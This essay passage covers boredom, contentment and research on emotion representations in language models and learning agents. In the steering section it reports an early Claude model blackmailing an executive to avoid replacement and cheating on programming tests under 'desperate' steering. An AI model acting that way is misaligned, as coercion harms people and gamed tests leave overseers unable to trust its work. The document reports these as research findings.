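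What bores people could differ between societies even if boredom serves the same function in all of them, so this need not mean that boredom is not universal, as Live Science suggests. Knowing what relieves Warlpiri boredom would help. If a film or a fishing trip is enough for a bored person at Yuendumu, her state is much like the one in the meeting, but if only company relieves it, it may be closer to loneliness.

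The historical claim that boredom is modern is also doubtful. In the fourth century, the monk Evagrius Ponticus described a demon that makes the sun seem hardly to move, so that a monk keeps looking out of the window to see how long it is until his meal. Evagrius blamed a demon rather than a lack of stimulation, but the slow time, restlessness and wish to be elsewhere are familiar features of boredom. Modern life may have given more people the leisure to be bored and a word for the feeling. Stronger evidence that boredom is not universal would be a healthy society whose members could spend days in a bare room without becoming restless.

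### Would an efficient machine get bored?

Any agent that learns has to choose between exploiting the best option it has found and exploring in the hope of a better one. Suppose an agent that cares only about good lunches knows a café that scores 6. An untried café has a 20 percent chance of scoring 9 and an 80 percent chance of scoring 2, and the scores never change.

On average, the first visit to the new café scores 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4, which is much worse than 6. After that, the agent can always go to the better of the two cafés, for an average of 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.6. With *n* lunches left, it should expect to gain this much by exploring:

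gain = 3.4 + 6.6(*n* − 1) − 6*n* = 0.6*n* − 3.2

With five lunches left, the gain is −0.2, so the agent should stay where it is. With six, the gain is 0.4, and with thirty it is 14.8. Boredom might have evolved because it made animals explore when exploring was worthwhile.

An efficient agent might not get bored. *In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, 2009) describes a machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. At first it puts a lot of effort into finding better methods, but as searching becomes less useful, it spends more and more of its time repeating the best method it has found. Yudkowsky thinks evolution may have given people boredom to make them explore, but that people now want novelty for its own sake, just as they enjoy sex when they are using contraception. Aliens without this value might play the best level of the best video game for ever.

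One commenter replies that boredom is useful for almost any goal. An agent that searches efficiently avoids searching the same places again, and the commenter counts this as boredom. On this view, the paperclip machine stops exploring only because Yudkowsky imagines that it has nothing useful left to discover, but a task as large as expanding through the galaxy would take a very long time to learn to do well.

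In the café example, both can be right. Once the agent has found a café that scores 9, it should eat there every day, as Yudkowsky expects. But if chefs keep leaving, what the agent knows will go out of date, and it will have to keep exploring.

The dispute is easier to settle if we separate switching in order to learn from disliking repetition for its own sake. We could test for this by telling an agent every café's score and guaranteeing that none will change. An agent that switched only to learn will then always go to the best café. But suppose a diner dislikes repetition, and enjoys each consecutive lunch at the same café one point less than the last. If the best café scores 9, she would enjoy her fifth lunch in a row there at only 5, so she would do better at a café that scores 6, although she has nothing to learn there.

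People often behave like this diner. Burn and colleagues cite a study in which people who ate the same sauce once a week for ten weeks found it more boring than people who had three flavours. They presumably had little left to learn about the sauce. But another of Yudkowsky's commenters points out that some people happily play *Mario Kart* thousands of times, so people vary a good deal in how much they dislike repetition. Other animals may also value discovery for its own sake. Thau (2026) reports in *Wouldn't you like to know?* that mice will give up part of a reward to learn whether one is coming, even when knowing does not help them get it.

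The commenter is probably right that most agents in a large or changing world would keep switching, but Yudkowsky is right that this would not give them our dislike of repetition. A program could try a new café every tenth day with no internal state that builds up as it repeats itself, and a functionalist should not call that program bored. An agent would be a much better candidate for boredom if it had something like the man's error signal, one that grew during monotony and made the agent look for almost anything else.

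The commenter treats whether such agents would feel bored as a side issue, because the debate was about what kind of civilisation they would build. The issue is central for anyone asking whether they share our boredom, and their switching does not show whether they feel bored.

### Contentment without a reward

The same loop may also explain contentment. Trudel and colleagues place relaxation at the lower end of the comfortable range, where a person makes little effort but doesn't want to be more engaged. A woman on a park bench may be doing as little as the man in the meeting, but she has no wish to be anywhere else.

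In 2016, Cordaro and three colleagues reviewed ideas of contentment across cultures and philosophical traditions. They defined it as a sense of completeness, in which a person's present situation seems enough. Cordaro reports that people in Bhutan have a word for this, *chokkshay*, which he translates as "the knowledge of enough". The review is good evidence that people in many places have had the concept. It is weaker evidence of how often they feel content, since a tradition might recommend contentment because it is rare.

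Cordaro also led the five-country study of posed expressions, which included contentment, but a pose only shows what someone thinks contentment looks like.

Joy and contentment are both pleasant, but joy is more activated and usually follows good news. Joy makes people want to celebrate or tell a friend, while contentment doesn't prompt them to do anything in particular. Contentment differs from satiety, which is the end of one appetite. A diner who cannot finish her potatoes may still want cake, and someone who is full can still be miserable.

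This suggests how to look for contentment in animals. A rat that has merely had enough of one food should still be interested in a different food or a new object. A contented rat should be less eager for any of them, but so should an apathetic one. Three of Meagher and Mason's mink, all from the enriched cages, slept for more than three minutes during a test. They may have been contented or just sleepy. Purring is no clearer a sign, because cats purr when they are injured as well as when someone strokes them.

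Adding a judgement-bias test could separate contentment from apathy. An animal that showed little interest in new things but still made optimistic choices would be calm and in a good state, which is close to what people mean by contentment. If food, grooming and play each reduced only the desire for more of the same, with no lasting effect in common, that would be evidence against a general state of contentment in mammals. Among people, the clearest counterexample would be a healthy population whose members were never both calm and pleased, even with all their needs met, and always looked for something more.

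## Emotion representations in language models

Unlike a mink, a large language model has no body, no evolved brain and no ancestors in common with us. Its developers train it to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, most of it written by people, and then train it further to respond as a helpful assistant. It may write "I'm so sorry" to someone whose dog has died, but it has processed a great many condolences and could be repeating them. To find out whether it is doing more than that, researchers can record every number inside the model and change any of them, and nobody can do the equivalent with a mouse's brain.

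In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

### How to extract an emotion vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. A series of layers then revises these numbers to take account of the surrounding text. Sofroniew's team looked for patterns in the numbers that went with particular emotions:

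1. They chose 171 emotion words, such as "happy" and "desperate", and had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character has that emotion.
2. They fed the stories back into the model and averaged its activity over each one, starting at the fiftieth token, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
3. They averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the average for all 171.
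4. They removed patterns that were also prominent in emotionally neutral text.

An emotion vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to an emotion concept. If a model had only two internal numbers, and they averaged 5 and 1 in stories about fear but 3 and 2 across all the stories, its vector for fear would be the difference, (2, −1). A new passage would count as fearful if it raised the first number and lowered the second.

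The vectors respond to more than emotion words. When a user mentioned taking the painkiller Tylenol, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose to a dangerous level, although nothing else in the message changed.

Vectors for similar emotions also point in similar directions. The direction along which the 171 vectors differ most accounts for 26 percent of their variation, and a second direction accounts for 15 percent. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in a 1977 study, positions along the first direction correlated with valence at 0.81, and those along the second correlated with arousal at 0.66 (1 would be a perfect match). The model therefore arranges emotion concepts roughly as people do. But more than half of the variation lies in other directions, and fear and anger have similar valence and arousal, so we can learn little from these correlations about how the model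 distinguishes the two.

### Steering

A vector could match human ratings without affecting the model's behavior. Researchers test for an effect by steering, which means adding a multiple of the vector to the model's activity as it processes text. In the two-number example, they might add (1, −0.5) at every token and see how the model's behavior changes.

Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude which it preferred in pairs drawn from 64 activities. They converted its choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players from their game results. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

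They then steered the model while it processed the descriptions of half the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if one activity leads another by *d* points:

P(the model chooses the leader) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

If two activities start with equal scores and one gains 212 points, the model should choose that one 77 percent of the time. If it loses 303 points instead, the model should choose it 15 percent of the time.

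These effects are large, but they may come from changes in how the model interprets the activities. Someone choosing between two jobs would be put off by the word "hostile" in one of the advertisements without feeling hostile herself.

Emotion vectors also affect what a model does. In one experiment, an early version of Claude played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the emails that the company was about to replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair, and it blackmailed the executive 22 percent of the time. Steering with the "desperate" vector made blackmail more common, and steering with "calm" made it less common. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), adds that "desperate" also made the model cheat more often on programming tasks it could not solve honestly. In some cases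 its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical as it cheated, so the vector does more than make emotional words more likely.

Steering shows what happens when researchers add a pattern, but not how much the model normally relies on it. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, removed the directions for eight emotions from two small Qwen models. This made the models worse at telling positive tweets from negative ones, by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing random directions of matched size did. For sentences from film reviews, the extra loss was 0.7 and 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. The models evidently use these directions a little, but they can judge sentiment fairly well without them.

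### The search for a lasting state

On the functionalist account, fear should outlast whatever caused it. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a persistent emotional state in one character, such as the assistant, and did not find one. Their emotion vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. If Claude writes a story about a grieving widow, the vectors represent her grief for as long as it matters to the text.

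The model represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's. But it uses the same representations whether the speaker is the user or the assistant, and these representations changed little when the researchers renamed the user and assistant "Person 1" and "Person 2". We would expect this of an author keeping track of characters, who can describe a character's terror without being afraid.

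The team also trained a classifier to detect a character's emotion even when the character was hiding it or talking about something else. On new dialogues of the same kinds, it picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39 and 83 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded only weakly, and mostly to passages with little emotional content, probably because it had learned quirks of the dialogues.

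The model might still have a lasting state in some form the researchers did not look for. It can also refer back to any earlier part of a conversation, so it could work out an emotion again when needed. During one impossible programming task, the "desperate" vector rose after each failed attempt and fell once a cheat had passed the tests. This resembles the fruit flies' response to repeated shadows, but the record of the failures was still part of the text the model was processing. The model may have worked out the emotion again from that record each time, rather than carrying it forward in a lasting state.

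One way to tell the difference would be to steer a model with "afraid" while it processed a dull paragraph, stop steering, and then ask it unrelated questions. If its answers were unusually cautious for a while, the fear must have persisted through something other than the text.

### Other models, and the words themselves

The basic arrangement of emotions is not peculiar to Claude. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the extraction on Google's Gemma 2 27B, in a version without assistant training. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, tried two smaller models and reported the best match in any layer. The table gives the correlations with human ratings:

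| Model | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 27B, before any layer runs | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | up to 0.83 | up to 0.41 |
| Apertus-8B | up to 0.76 | up to 0.45 |

The match is robust for valence but not for arousal. In Gemma 2 27B, the arousal match appeared reliably only in the later layers and with the full set of 171 emotions, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated. Van der Ben's team found that it depended on which model wrote the stories. For both models they tested, the match was at least 0.41 with stories by Gemma and at most 0.21 with stories by Apertus.

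The third row of the table matters most for interpreting the others. Before its first layer runs, a model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers, called a static embedding, that doesn't depend on context. Hollowell built emotion vectors by averaging these embeddings over the words of each story. These vectors already matched human valence moderately, and "afraid" and "scared" already pointed in nearly the same direction. The words that occur in stories about each emotion are therefore enough to produce much of the arrangement. The later layers add most of the match for arousal. Sofroniew's team had expected something like this and did not consider the arrangement itself surprising.

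*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) compares emotion vectors in six Gemma 2 models: three sizes, each with and without assistant training. For each pair of models, Hollowell left out a fifth of the emotions and found the rotation and rescaling that best matched the first model's remaining vectors to the second's. Hollowell then used that transformation to predict the left-out emotions' vectors in the second model. The second model's vector nearest to the prediction was for the correct emotion in all but one of 2,565 cases.

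That common mapping looks excellent, and much better than any researchers have found between two people. But the six models come from one company's family and processed the same stories. The test is also easier than matching without labels, because the map starts from pairs of emotions with the same name. When Hollowell drew the two sets of vectors from different stories, a simple comparison of the words in those stories, without a language model, still matched about 88 percent of emotions correctly. This was as accurate as matching with the models, and deleting the names of the emotions made no difference. Two models' vectors for fear can therefore match because stories about fear tend to use the same words.

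In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) used three models that process pictures as well as text. They extracted vectors for Ekman's six emotions from stories, photographs of faces, and computer-generated portraits and scenes. The vectors' match with human valence ratings was fairly stable, but their match with arousal ratings was generally weaker and varied a lot with the source. With only six emotions, one misplaced emotion can change a correlation considerably.

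Vectors from stories affected how the models interpreted faces about as much as vectors from pictures did. The effect was also quite specific to emotion. Steering one model changed its judgement of the emotion in 47 percent of photographs, but its judgement of gender in only 2 percent.

The arrangement of the six emotions depended more on which pictures or stories researchers showed a model than on which model they used. With one collection of photographs, disgust was nearer to happiness, and fear nearer to anger, than with the other sources.

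### Goldenberg and Gross's objections

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argue that these findings don't amount to emotion, even in the functional sense. In their view, the two main functions of emotions are to interpret a situation and to reorganise how the mind deals with it. An episode of fear, for example, keeps attention narrow, decisions fast and the person ready to act until it ends. Their objection doesn't depend on Claude lacking a face, a heartbeat or feelings.

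They accept that Claude does some of the first job. But they point out that human emotions vary from one instance to the next and show no consistent pattern in the brain. A single, consistent vector for fear therefore looks to them more like the meaning of the word "fear" than the emotion itself.

This objection is weaker than it seems. An emotion vector is an average over 1,200 stories, and an average can be computed however much the stories differ. Similarly, a classifier can learn an average pattern for anger that no instance of anger has. So the vectors don't show that every instance of fear in Claude is alike. Even if they did, the finding would be consistent with functionalism.

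Goldenberg and Gross's objection about reorganisation is much better. They acknowledge that steering with the vectors can raise the rate of blackmail from 22 to 72 percent, or reduce it to 0, but they think the vectors affect the model's output in the same way as any other feature of the context. The computation that produces each token has a fixed structure, and they see no narrowing of attention, faster processing or lasting shift in motivation.

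A fear vector could narrow a language model's attention without any change to the network, because how much weight the model gives to each earlier token depends on its current activity. Likewise, a person's brain is not rewired in the second it takes to notice a snake. The vector could also speed up decisions, in a sense, by shortening the reasoning that the model writes before it acts. The experiments on Claude mostly measured what it wrote and chose, so they do not show whether either effect occurs.

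According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026), the steering results are strong evidence that the model uses its emotion representations, but they do not yet show that these representations coordinate appraisal, attention, memory and readiness to act, as an emotion does. That seems right, because an actor told to "be desperate" also behaves differently, without necessarily being desperate.

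Goldenberg and Gross say they would accept that a language model had emotions if its emotion-like representations caused sustained changes across several kinds of processing. They already accept that groups have emotions on this basis, since members can share a fear that focuses everyone's attention on a threat and speeds up their decisions. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) describes a measure that could help, the ratio of a model's attention per emotional word to its attention per neutral word. But a high ratio would only show that emotional words stand out. To meet Goldenberg and Gross's standard, researchers would have to steer a model with its "afraid" representation and show that it then gave more weight to signs of danger, took fewer risks and decided sooner, and that these effects appeared and faded together.

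Meeting that demand would not show that the model feels anything, and Sofroniew's team do not claim that it does. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) combines theories of consciousness with evidence about current language models. The resulting probability that the models are conscious ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8 depending on the starting assumptions, so it reflects those assumptions as well as the evidence.

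### Why a match with humans proves so little

A language model's similarities to us have a common cause, because people wrote the text it learned from and supplied the ratings that researchers compare it with. The stories usually come from a language model that also learned from people. Anthropic says that Claude largely inherited the vectors from the stage of training in which it learned to predict text.

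A match is therefore weak evidence, because we would expect one whether or not emotions are universal. Suppose we begin undecided about whether any mind with emotions would arrange them by valence. A model trained on human text might show this arrangement with a probability of 0.95 if the claim is true, and 0.90 if only humans arrange emotions this way. Finding it should then raise our confidence only slightly:

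0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51 percent

For a mind that had never encountered anything human, the probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.20. The same finding would then raise our confidence to about 83 percent. (All of these probabilities are invented.)

The match is some evidence that valence is central to how people describe emotions, which would have been much harder to believe if models trained on human writing had shown no trace of valence. Comparing models each trained on a single language would be more informative. If the best map between an English model and a Japanese one regularly paired "fear" with a word for anger, that would be evidence that English and Japanese speakers have different emotion concepts, though not necessarily different feelings.

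The three views also differ on what it would take for a language model to have fear. On the first view, a model cannot have fear in our sense because it inherited no affect programs. A constructionist might find it significant that the model learned emotion concepts from words alone, but on Barrett's theory those concepts produce an emotion by preparing a body, which the model doesn't have. The functionalist view is the only one on which better steering experiments could establish that a model has fear.

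### Agents that have never read about fear

A more independent test would use agents that learn without human language. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and gradually learns to favour those that earn reward. The survey *Artificial Emotion* (2025) reports that humanoid iCub robots become more conservative as their batteries run down, and calls this behaviour "anxiety-like". The robots did not learn it from stories about anxious people. But the behaviour alone is weak evidence of anxiety, because a phone that dims its screen at 10 percent battery also becomes more conservative.

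Most of this research chooses an emotion and builds it into an agent. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) gives learning agents fear as a motive for avoiding deadly situations. *Grounding Insight* (2026) proposes an affect signal that would help people understand such agents, and cites a 2016 paper that derives fear and hope from what an agent anticipates. Wang (2025), in *Functional Emotion Modeling in Biomimetic Reinforcement Learning*, sketches a learner that starts with a few good and bad sensations and attaches their value to whatever it notices at the same time. When something threatens a learned source of reward, a marker protects that source's value while the learner deals with the threat. Wang calls this response anger.

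Such designs can show that a state like fear or anger is useful, but not that it would arise by itself, because the researcher decided beforehand which quantity to call fear.

Hollowell describes a study by Andy Han, the philosopher David Chalmers and Pavel Izmailov that avoids part of this problem by starting from reward instead of emotion words. They trained language models by reinforcement learning and found a direction in the models' activity that tracked how well things were going. This direction closely matched the valence direction of emotion vectors (*R*² = 0.948). But it was already partly present in models that had only learned to predict text, so reinforcement learning had made use of something the models probably learned from human writing.

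A better experiment would adapt the comparison of threatened and blocked animals to agents trained without human text or demonstrations, in a simulated world with food, predators and rivals. Researchers would look for recurring internal states without naming them, then test what caused each state and what effects it had. The best result for functionalists would be if threats and blocked paths produced different lasting states, and inducing each state in a safe place changed behaviour in a different way.

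The designers would still have chosen a world with predators and rivals, so this result would apply only to minds that face similar problems. It would be good evidence that fear and anger are common solutions to those problems, especially if agents with very different architectures developed them. If most agents did equally well with a single all-purpose alarm state, or with no lasting states, we would have much less reason to expect our emotions in minds that did not learn them from us.
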